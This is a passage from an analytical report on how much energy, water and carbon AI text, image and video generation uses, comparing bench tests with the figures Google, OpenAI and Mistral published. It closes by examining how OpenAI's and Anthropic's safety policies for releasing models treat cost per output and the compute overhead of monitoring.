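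Batching probably accounts for most of the gap. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token three- to fivefold. The smallest batches in their precision comparisons held eight requests, so going from one request to eight may save more. If that step saves another factor of five, batching would cut energy per token by a factor of 15 to 25. Serving software adds to this. Niu and colleagues found that vLLM used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than Transformers, the Hugging Face library that AI Energy Score uses. Together these effects would come to a factor of 20 to 40, close to the whole gap, although the factor of five is only an assumption and the other figures come from different models and machines.

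On the leaderboard, energy rises gradually with size among models that fit on one H100, from 17 Wh per thousand queries for Llama 3.1 8B to 56 Wh for the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5. Llama 3 70B needs several chips and uses 1,720 Wh, about 30 times as much as Yi-1.5, which is half its size. The extra chips spend much of their time idle when there is only one query to process, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a jump. The bigger models may also have written longer answers, but the leaderboard doesn't list answer lengths.

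Filling the batch doesn't guarantee low energy use per token. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for an average of 367 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, or about 2 joules per token. Niu and colleagues also batched their requests, but measured tens of joules per token for the same model on sixteen H100s. Energy use depends heavily on how engineers split a model across chips and how much memory is available. When Chung and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one H100, only 64 requests fitted in the batch. Adding a second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the minimum energy per token by 68 per cent.

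For a cost test, the difference in chip time matters more than the difference in electricity. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so using 1.72 Wh takes at least about 9 seconds of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about half a cent, which is the full list price of a 500-token GPT-4o answer. At 0.04 Wh, the minimum is about 0.2 seconds, or a hundredth of a cent. A company that served customers one at a time would struggle to make money on ordinary chat, while one that ran full batches could answer many queries for free.

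### Long reasoning

On version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer on B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's underlying design, used less than half as much energy (3.32 Wh), though its answers were a fifth shorter, averaging 8,968 tokens.

Memory may be part of the reason, since longer answers leave room for fewer requests in each batch. Chung and colleagues separated the two effects by running Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched off for chat and on for graduate-level science questions.

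| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 0.026 Wh | 0.61 Wh |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and each token took about twice the energy, so an answer took 23 times as much energy. Counting only the extra tokens would miss about half of the increase. Across all the models tested, the average ratio was 25.

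AI Energy Score's comparison of 40 open models reached a similar ratio, but the average needs caution because published reports of it differ. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) put the average difference at 100 times on 4 December 2025, and a version of the same story in Fortune (2025) put it at 30 a day later. The ratio also varied widely between models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-0.6B used 46 times as much energy as in ordinary text generation, and SmolLM3-3B used about 700 times as much. Answer length can affect energy use more than model size does. SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per query, while gpt-oss-120b used 8.5 Wh at its highest reasoning setting.

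These figures are also hard to convert from one chip to another. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied R1's 7.45 Wh on B200s by 2.8 to estimate that it would use 20.9 Wh on H100s. Chung and colleagues ran the same language models on both chips at matched speeds and found that the B200 used a median of 35 per cent less energy, which would put R1 at about 11.5 Wh on H100s. Their individual results ranged from 53 per cent more energy on the B200 to 82 per cent less, so neither conversion is dependable.

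### Images and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove the noise over a series of steps, usually 20 to 50. Each step runs the whole image or clip through the model, so energy use rises in proportion to the number of steps. It also rises with the resolution and, for video, the number of frames. Model size predicts energy use poorly. Hunyuan-DiT, an image model with 1.5 billion parameters, runs 50 steps and uses more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters and runs 28 steps.

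The 2025 results from AI Energy Score range from 0.19 to 1.64 Wh per image across twelve models. Chung and colleagues measured video generation in 2026, running each model with its developers' default settings on the most efficient B200 set-up they found. Each clip took about 7 to 322 Wh (26 kJ to 1.16 MJ).

| Output | Resolution and length | Energy per output | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, SDXL Turbo | 512 × 512 | 0.39 Wh | AI Energy Score |
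| Image, Stable Diffusion XL | 1024 × 1024 | 1.64 Wh | AI Energy Score |
| Clip, Wan 2.1 14B | 480 × 832 | about 80 Wh | Chung and colleagues |
| Clip, HunyuanVideo | 720p, 129 frames | 322 Wh | Chung and colleagues |

The image models ran at their usual resolutions. Stable Diffusion XL generates four times as many pixels as SDXL Turbo and used 4.2 times the energy. HunyuanVideo's 129-frame clip lasts a little over five seconds at 24 frames a second. Generating one took as much energy as about 6,300 average chat answers in the same set of tests.

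Batching should matter less for image models than for text models. Diffusion models already keep a chip close to its maximum power, which leaves less idle capacity for a fuller batch to use. AI Energy Score ran its image models in 32-bit numbers, twice the length it used for text, so its image figures are probably somewhat high.

At $0.08 per kWh, the electricity for the HunyuanVideo clip costs about 2.6 cents. The chip time costs much more. A B200 draws at most about 1,000 watts, so using 322 Wh would take one chip at least 19 minutes, which costs 64 cents even at the H100's rate of $2 an hour. A company that offers such clips free needs to gain far more from each one than from a chat answer.

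Queries that include images or video also use more energy. Chung and colleagues measured 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token for questions about images as for text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as much for questions about video. In the smallest model they examined, much of the increase came from the server's CPU, which couldn't prepare the video fast enough and left the AI chip idle.

### What a bench test leaves out

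Researchers can only test models they can run. AI Energy Score offers companies software for testing closed models on their own machines and uploading only the logs. The December 2025 leaderboard includes open models from OpenAI and Google, but none of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Figures for those models have to come from the companies or from estimates such as CLEER.

Real traffic is also more varied than a fixed set of prompts. None of the seven tasks in the 2026 ML.ENERGY tests is an agent session, where a model mostly reprocesses its own history. Niu and colleagues found that lengthening prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled Llama 3 70B's energy use per token.

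A company also has to decide how long its customers will wait. In the 2025 tests, Llama 3.1 8B used 44 per cent less energy per answer at 77 milliseconds per token, which is still faster than most people read, than in its fastest configuration. Tests can measure this trade-off between speed and energy, but outsiders don't know which speed a company has chosen.

Bench tests measure machines only while they are working. A commercial service also keeps spare machines running for busy periods and breakdowns, and Google includes their electricity in its figure for Gemini. ML.ENERGY's results and the per-query estimates from Oviedo and colleagues cover only full servers.

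## Energy figures the companies publish

A company that runs a model knows what outsiders have to estimate, such as how long its machines stand idle and how many prompts they answer. Three companies published figures for text answers in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one for ChatGPT in June, the French developer Mistral AI published one in July, and Google published one in August. Google's figure, 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to its Gemini app, is the only one of the three published with a detailed account of how the company measured electricity. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called it the most transparent estimate yet from one of the big AI companies.

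### From power supplies to a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues, who work for Google, began by listing every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. Google's records show which machines ran each model and for how long. A machine here means one or more trays of AI chips and the host tray that runs them, which holds an ordinary processor and memory. The power supplies record what the trays draw. For each model, the calculation is

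energy per prompt = Σ (*P* × *t* × PUE) ÷ *Q*

where *P* is a machine's average power in a given hour, *t* is the time for which it was assigned to the model, busy or idle, and *Q* is the number of prompts the model answered. The sum covers every machine and every hour over at least a day.

Google then splits the total into parts. These invented numbers reproduce its breakdown. Suppose a machine in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1 draws 4 kW on average over a day, including 6 hours idling at 1.6 kW, and answers 440,000 prompts.

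- Machine: 4 × 24 = 96 kWh
- Machine and building: 96 × 1.1 = 105.6 kWh, so cooling and power conversion take 9.6 kWh
- Idle hours: 1.6 × 6 = 9.6 kWh
- Active hours: 105.6 − 9.6 − 9.6 = 86.4 kWh, which the chips and the host share 70 to 30
- Per prompt: 105.6 kWh ÷ 440,000 = 0.24 Wh

In this example the machine is idle for a quarter of the day, and those hours account for 9 per cent of the electricity. A chip costs its owner the same per hour whether or not it is in use, so an energy breakdown understates the cost of spare capacity. Google reports how much energy its idle machines use but not how many hours they are idle.

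One version of its real breakdown for May 2025 covers the whole fleet. The other imitates a bench test by counting only the AI chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Part of the 2025 figure (Wh per prompt) | Whole fleet | Best tenth of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04, not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02, not counted |
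| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 0.01, not counted |
| Google's total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Google's two totals, 0.24 and 0.10 Wh, differ by a factor of 2.4, only partly because the lower one leaves out everything except the chips. Counting only the chips lowers the total from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Choosing the best data centres lowers it further to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4. If Google had counted every part in its best data centres, the total would have been 0.17 Wh.

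The breakdown helps in interpreting bench tests, which mostly measure chips alone. At Google the host adds 43 per cent to the chips' energy, more than the 30 per cent that AI Energy Score suggests, and all the extra parts together bring the total to 1.72 times the chips' energy. *MIT Technology Review* doubled bench results, which was slightly too much for Google's fleet but may be right for a less efficient one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that models use after their initial training, multiplies chip power by 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment and then by a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.09.

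Google left out training, data storage, users' own devices and the internet connection between user and data centre. It also left out the network inside the data centre, which it judged negligible for a text prompt. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google published no number to support that judgement. These omissions are reasonable when estimating the energy added by one more prompt, but they make the figure unsuitable as an average of total energy use per prompt.

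### What the "median" prompt is

Google describes 0.24 Wh as the energy of the median text prompt. Usually that would mean measuring each prompt, lining them all up and taking the one in the middle. Elsworth and colleagues instead calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and count up the ranking until they reach half of all the prompts. They report the average for the model at that point. Again with invented numbers, an app with three models might look like this:

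| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 0.24 Wh | 12% |
| Standard | 30% | 1 Wh | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10% | 8 Wh | 64% |

The light model handles 60 per cent of prompts, including the median one, so the published median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is 1.24 Wh, about five times as high. If the light model's share fell to 49 per cent, the median would jump to 1 Wh with the same machines and models.

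Google prefers the median because a few prompts distort the mean. Some of these prompts go to models with little traffic, whose machines are mostly idle, and others involve very large numbers of tokens. The size of these outliers also changes a lot over time. The median is a fair choice for describing what a typical user does, and Mytton considers it justified, but he still wanted Google to publish percentiles because the median could hide the heaviest prompts.

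*Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* (Calma, 2025), an article in The Verge, reports objections from two researchers whose work Google cites. Shaolei Ren is an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao calculated the 3 Wh figure for ChatGPT in 2023 under the name Alex de Vries. Both say that Google compares its median with their averages, which makes the gap between their results and Google's look larger than it is. Ren also criticises Google for not giving the number of words or tokens in its median prompt.

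Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a median, and nobody outside Google can tell how far it is from the mean. In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the average over a whole fleet was a little more than twice the median. The same ratio would put Google's mean at roughly 0.5 Wh, but Google's mix of models could be quite different from the simulated one. The figure is also hard to compare with others because Google did not publish a token count. A prompt that uses 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules, uses 8.6 joules per token if the answer has 100 tokens and 0.86 if it has 1,000.

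A cost test needs to use the mean, which includes the outliers that Google removes from its headline figure. Those outliers matter most for a deployment decision because they come from the models whose release, price or limits are most in doubt.

### Two ways to count the carbon

Google also reports that the median prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Location-based counting uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grids, which gave 345 g per kWh for Google's data centres in 2024. Market-based counting credits Google for the clean electricity it buys, which lowers the rate to 94 g per kWh.

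- Location-based: 0.00024 kWh × 345 g = 0.083 g
- Market-based: 0.00024 kWh × 94 g = 0.023 g

Google uses the market-based result and adds 0.010 g, mostly for manufacturing the machines, to reach 0.03 g. With the location-based result, the total would be about 0.09 g, nearly three times as much.

Ren and de Vries-Gao told Calma that Google should have reported both market-based and location-based emissions, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for counting emissions, recommends. Ren called the location-based number the "groundtruth". Elsworth and colleagues say they follow the Protocol's market-based standard, and they present Google's clean power purchases as part of how it reduces the impact of a prompt. They print both emissions rates, so a reader can calculate the missing location-based figure. Mytton thinks the market-based method makes sense for an average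 across a global fleet, but that leaving out the location-based figure makes it too easy to accuse Google of hiding emissions.

The choice between location-based and market-based accounting matters more each year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes both totals for the whole business, and Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the 2025 numbers. Emissions from purchased energy were 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method, or roughly 344 and 64 g per kWh of Alphabet's total energy use. The grids Google uses emitted about as much per kWh as the year before, but the market-based rate fell by a third, so a prompt that used the same electricity would have appeared a third cleaner by that method.

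That improvement is real only if Google's contracts led somebody to build clean power stations that would not otherwise exist, which the accounts can't show. According to the accounts, two buyers outside Europe may both count the same clean electricity, because the data needed to prevent it aren't available. The location-based figure was 15 times the market-based one in North America but only 1.2 times in Asia and the Pacific.

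Manufacturing makes up less than a third of the carbon per prompt that Google publishes. In Alphabet's accounts, however, equipment and buildings, together with a small amount from the use of its products, produced 9.0 million tonnes in 2025, more than three times the market-based emissions from energy. One reason for the difference is that company accounts record the emissions from making a new server in the year of purchase, whereas Google's per-prompt figure spreads them over the server's life. Google is also buying much more equipment than the Gemini app needs.

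A smaller problem is that the narrow carbon figure seems to use a wider boundary than the narrow energy figure. At 94 g per kWh, using 0.10 Wh would emit 0.009 g, but Elsworth and colleagues give 0.016 g. That matches 0.17 Wh, the energy with every part counted.

The dispute over location-based and market-based emissions makes very little difference to a cost test on ordinary text. If a company charged itself an illustrative $200 per tonne of carbon, the charge for one prompt would be $0.000017 using location-based emissions and $0.000005 using market-based emissions. The higher charge would nearly double the cost of the electricity, but it is about one three-hundredth of the $0.005 list price of a 500-token GPT-4o answer.

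### Water at the data centre and at the power station

Data centres often evaporate water to cool their machines. Google multiplied the energy of a prompt, without the building's overhead, by its average water use of 1.15 litres per kWh:

0.22 Wh × 1.15 = 0.25 mL

Google's published water figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.26 mL, or about five drops. It leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, which is the main complaint in Calma's article. Ren said Google was "hiding the critical information". According to the OECD, this indirect use makes up 80 per cent or more of the total in many regions.

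Google's reason for excluding the water used by power plants, as quoted on the website Live in the Future, is that it "does not fully control water consumption at power plants". This fits the paper's general rule of counting only what Google operates. But Google does count the carbon those plants emit, which it doesn't control either.

Leaving out the water used at power stations also affects comparisons between data centres. Evaporating water reduces the electricity needed for cooling, and Google plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. An air-cooled site uses almost no water on site but may need more electricity, and so more water at the power station. A figure that covers only on-site water would show the saving but not this increase. Air cooling may still be the right choice in a dry region, where a litre of water matters more than in a wet one.

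The missing water can be roughly estimated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes that power generation consumes 1.29 litres per kWh, so 0.24 Wh would add 0.31 mL, bringing the total to about 0.57 mL, or eleven drops. If indirect water makes up 80 per cent of the total, as the OECD says of many regions, the total is 1.3 mL.

Neither result comes close to the 50 mL that Google cites from Ren's earlier work. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Ren co-wrote, estimated that the older model GPT-3 used half a litre of water for 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 mL each. Ren told Calma that Google's comparison is misleading because the older estimate includes indirect water. That is true, but including indirect water can explain only a small part of the gap. At 2.44 litres per kWh for cooling and generation together, 10 to 50 mL would require about 4 to 20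 Wh per answer. Most of the difference must therefore come from the energy assumed for each answer or from power stations that use much more water.

ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* went further and presented 50 mL as the true figure for a prompt once indirect water is included. That figure implies more than 200 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, criticised Calma's headline, saying it would reinforce a widespread belief that chatbots add significantly to a person's water use. Google's boundary is too narrow for a figure it calls comprehensive, but with a wider boundary one text prompt still uses around a millilitre of water.

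### A 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. These multiply to about 32, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. Google's market-based carbon rate also fell 1.4-fold, from 135 to 94 g per kWh, which contributed to a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt.

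Google's figures imply that its median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh (0.24 Wh × 33). That is more than twice the 3 Wh that de Vries estimated for ChatGPT, which many people, including OpenAI, now dismiss as far too high. If Google's starting figure is right, outside estimates of several watt-hours were plausible for at least one chatbot of the time.

The starting figure may also reflect Google's way of finding the median. If the middle prompt went to a large or little-used model in 2024 and to a light one in 2025, the published median would fall steeply even if neither model had become more efficient. Google attributes some of its gains to small models such as Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, which it trains with the help of larger ones. It doesn't say how much of the factor of 23 comes from moving users to smaller models and how much from reducing the energy used by models of a given ability.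 Google says the answers improved over the same period, so moving people to a model that uses less energy and serves them as well does save energy, but the factor of 23 doesn't mean that each model became 23 times as efficient. This distinction may help explain why Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use.

The change in machine time matters more to a cost test than the change in energy. The part of the carbon figure that comes mostly from manufacturing fell 36-fold, and Google says the main reason was that each prompt took fewer machine-hours. Because Google spreads a machine's manufacturing emissions over its working life, that fall is a rough guide to the fall in chip time. If the cost of a typical answer fell by anything like that much in a year, a feature that failed a cost test at launch could easily pass twelve months later,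 and withdrawing it permanently would have been a mistake.

In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, their summary for the public, Vahdat and Dean (2025) state that the figure is a snapshot, that it doesn't indicate future performance and that no independent third party has verified it. Google's total electricity use rose 37 per cent in 2025, after rising 27 per cent the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

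### OpenAI's number in brackets

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post about the future of AI, Altman writes in a parenthesis that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water. He does not explain how he got these figures.

Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, lists details that a reader would need to use the number but that Altman doesn't give: which models it covers, whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, whether images and documents count, and whether the energy includes cooling and storage. The "average" might be the mean, which would make 0.34 Wh more useful for a cost test than Google's median because it would reflect the energy used by long answers. It might equally be the average for an ordinary short question.

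Altman probably counted only the water used at the data centre. His water figure implies 0.95 litres per kWh, close to Google's rate for on-site cooling. Generating the electricity at 1.29 litres per kWh would take 0.44 mL, more than his whole figure. The true rate, however, depends on where OpenAI's machines are.

The figure also predates GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later. According to BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?*, the company shared no energy information for that model. The best evidence for 0.34 Wh as a figure for ordinary chat in mid-2025 is that calculations from outside the company were close to it.

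In the sentence before the parenthesis, Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall to near the cost of electricity as companies automate the building of data centres. The electricity for a GPT-4o answer was about 0.5% of its list price, so the prediction implies a very large fall in all other costs. If it came true, energy per query would become a fair measure of compute cost.

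### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

Mistral AI counted much more than Google did. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out a life-cycle assessment of the Mistral Large 2 model, adding up its effects from the manufacture of its equipment onwards. ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, supported the work, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent, consumes 45 mL of water and uses up minerals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony, a scarce metal that such assessments use as a reference unit.

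| Question | Google | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is one unit? | Median text prompt, by Google's ranking of models | "Average query", undefined | 400-token answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon | 0.03 g, market-based | Not given | 1.14 g, location-based |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling only | 0.32 mL, boundary not given | 45 mL, including manufacturing |
| Outside check | None | None | Two consultancies |

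Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's. Location-based counting raises Google's total to about 0.09 g, which reduces the ratio to 12. Differences in model size, chips, batching, answer length and how much manufacturing is counted could all contribute to the gap.

Mistral doesn't publish energy use in watt-hours, and readers can't work it out from its other figures. If all 1.14 g came from electricity at Google's location-based rate, the answer would have used 3.3 Wh. If all 45 mL came from cooling and power generation at the rates above, it would have used 18 Wh. These estimates differ more than fivefold, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for Mistral's data centres. Both are far above the 0.04 Wh that bench tests found for a 70-billion-parameter open model in full batches.

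Mistral calls its figures for a single answer "marginal impacts". They include a share of the emissions from building the servers, which are marginal only when the existing servers are full. For a cost test on a feature that would need new servers, Mistral's figures are more appropriate than figures that leave these emissions out.

The assessment also puts the model's total footprint at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral calls this the training footprint but gives it as the figure after 18 months of use. TechSpot reports that training and use together account for 85.5 per cent of the emissions, which suggests that the total covers both. At 1.14 g per answer, the model would emit as much again after about 18 billion answers.

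This comparison shows how much Google's exclusion of training could matter. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day passes 18 billion in under three weeks, while one that answers a million a day would need 49 years. Mistral recommends that developers track the ratio between a model's use and its whole life-cycle impact to tell whether the training was worth it. It is the only one of the three companies to propose a measure that could count against releasing a model that few people will use.

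Mistral also found that impact rises roughly in proportion to model size for the same number of tokens, and it advises customers to choose the smallest model that suits the job. Mistral sells small models, so it benefits from this advice. It calls the study a first approximation, mainly because chip makers don't publish the resources used to manufacture a chip.

### What the companies have not published

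The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) include no newer figure per prompt. According to theheartoftech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold falls. Google's latest public measurement therefore still describes May 2025, although the company has since replaced its main models.

OpenAI has not published any energy measurements together with the method used to obtain them. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students that the company updated in June 2026, says that energy benchmarks for models such as GPT-4 aren't yet public. To rebut the claim of 3 Wh per query, the page cites Epoch AI's calculation of 0.3 Wh and doesn't mention Altman's number. OpenAI could replace that calculation with a measurement from its own machines.

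According to Brainpool AI, Anthropic had disclosed neither its energy use per query nor its total emissions by mid-2026. The *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026), written for the benchmarking company Vals AI and dated September 2026, found that developers still offered little transparency, so it used estimates instead. Adolf's October 2026 comparison still relies on the 2025 figures from Altman and Google.

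De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, points out that company-wide reports don't separate AI from other computing, and that many don't give enough information to work out the total for a company's data centres. He wants governments to require more disclosure, and some laws have begun to.

None of the three companies has published a separate figure for an image, a video or an agent session. Google's 0.24 Wh figure also excludes its AI search summaries and the models it sells to developers. But Google ranks its models by energy per prompt, which requires an average for each model, so it already has the energy data that a cost test of the Gemini app would need.

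## What the companies' written release rules weigh

Several large developers have published safety policies that set conditions for releasing their most capable models, called frontier models. If companies used energy data from their own machines to decide which models to release, these policies would be an obvious place to say so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make release depend on the risk of severe harm, and neither limits the energy or chip time an output may use. Both companies' policies do consider cost, but mostly in the opposite way from a cost test, treating a dangerous ability as more serious the cheaper it is to use.

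### OpenAI: a ceiling on risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

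The process before a release has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and collects the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.
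3. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

At step 4 of OpenAI's framework, the group considers the model's abilities, the harm they could cause, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. That list doesn't include the model's usefulness or its running cost. A model with too much risk therefore fails however useful it is, whereas under a cost test a valuable enough output can justify any expense.

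The passage closest to a commercial consideration is a promise that the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That refers to the burden safety measures place on the company, not to what the model costs to run.

The framework also barely covers the choices that most affect cost per output. Two common ways to make a model cheaper to serve are distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantisation, which stores the weights in shorter numbers. If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for the cheaper version unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. OpenAI does review an existing model again after a significant change in how it offers the model. Its examples of such changes are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding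 major features; they don't include price cuts or new usage limits.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its new model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

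OpenAI published its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. The fullest public summary is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model now goes through three stages, from research to use by OpenAI's own staff to public release. Before each move, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can stop training or delay a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, and the board committee still oversees the process.

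Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks its most advanced models with automated tools to see whether the safeguards hold, and reviews any alarms the model set off during staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. OpenAI then publishes the safety results, along with the model's performance, in a document called a system card.

OpenAI could most easily apply a cost test at the staff stage, when employees use the model for real work before the public gets it. The company can then see which tasks the model does well and how much chip time they take. However, 日本時事新聞 reports that the purpose of this stage is to observe the model's behaviour and use those observations in the release decision.

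### Anthropic: risk against benefit

One stated aim of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is to ensure, from the point of view of the world at large, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and sabotage by AI systems, so these costs are harms to the world, not computing bills.

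Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released. The report must explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks. A new model doesn't automatically get its own report, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. If Anthropic uses that argument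 when the risk across the industry is high, it must also describe any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones, including any contribution to safety research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), under revision since August 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| What the company must show | Safeguards make the risk of severe harm low enough | Benefits justify the remaining risk |
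| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Role of the model's benefits | Not a listed factor | Weighed against catastrophic risk |
| Where cost comes up | The cost of causing harm | The cost of replacing researchers with AI |

Anthropic could in principle consider the value of outputs in its release decisions through this comparison of risk and benefit, but the comparison is too coarse to serve as a cost test. Anthropic can assess similar models together, sets no unit for measuring benefit, and weighs benefit against the chance of a catastrophe. A popular feature that produced millions of trivial answers a day would barely affect the result.

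In the policy, Anthropic names energy, along with robotics and weapons development, as a research field where AI that automated the work of top teams could upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public history of the policy since 2023, and none of the changes it describes up to May 2026 concerns energy use or the cost of inference.

Google DeepMind's policy has the same basic structure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a mediocre model would not reach one however much electricity it used per answer.

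### Cheap outputs count as more dangerous

Cost per output does affect one threshold directly. Anthropic applies its strictest recommendations to models that can automate AI research. One way to reach that threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which the company defines as within a factor of five.

Suppose the researchers cost $1 billion a year. A model that could do all their work for $4 billion of computing would meet the threshold, but one that needed $8 billion would not. If better chips and software then halved the cost of running the second model, it would meet the threshold with no new abilities. Such a fall seems quite possible, since Google's figures show that the machine time used for its median prompt dropped steeply in a single year.

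A model can cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting the cost condition if it doubles the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's equivalent thresholds include no cost condition. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, and one way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024.

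OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with older tools at the same scale or "for that cost". An attack that used to cost $10 million could therefore qualify if AI cut the cost to $10,000.

In a safety policy, a high cost per output is reassuring because it limits how much harm anyone can afford to do, but in a cost test it counts against release. A company that makes a model ten times cheaper to run will therefore pass a cost test more easily but may face stricter safety conditions. Anyone adding a cost test to these policies would have to keep the two uses of cost per output separate.

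### What safeguards add to the cost of an output

Safety rules also make outputs more expensive. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company, and the monitoring takes compute. Constantin estimates the new system's overhead at about 20 per cent.

If the same percentage applied to the chip time for a 500-token GPT-4o answer, which costs about $0.00056, monitoring would add roughly $0.00011. That is a fiftieth of the answer's list price but nearly five times its electricity cost. A safeguard can therefore affect a cost test more than electricity does, and a feature that barely breaks even could fail the test once the company starts monitoring it.

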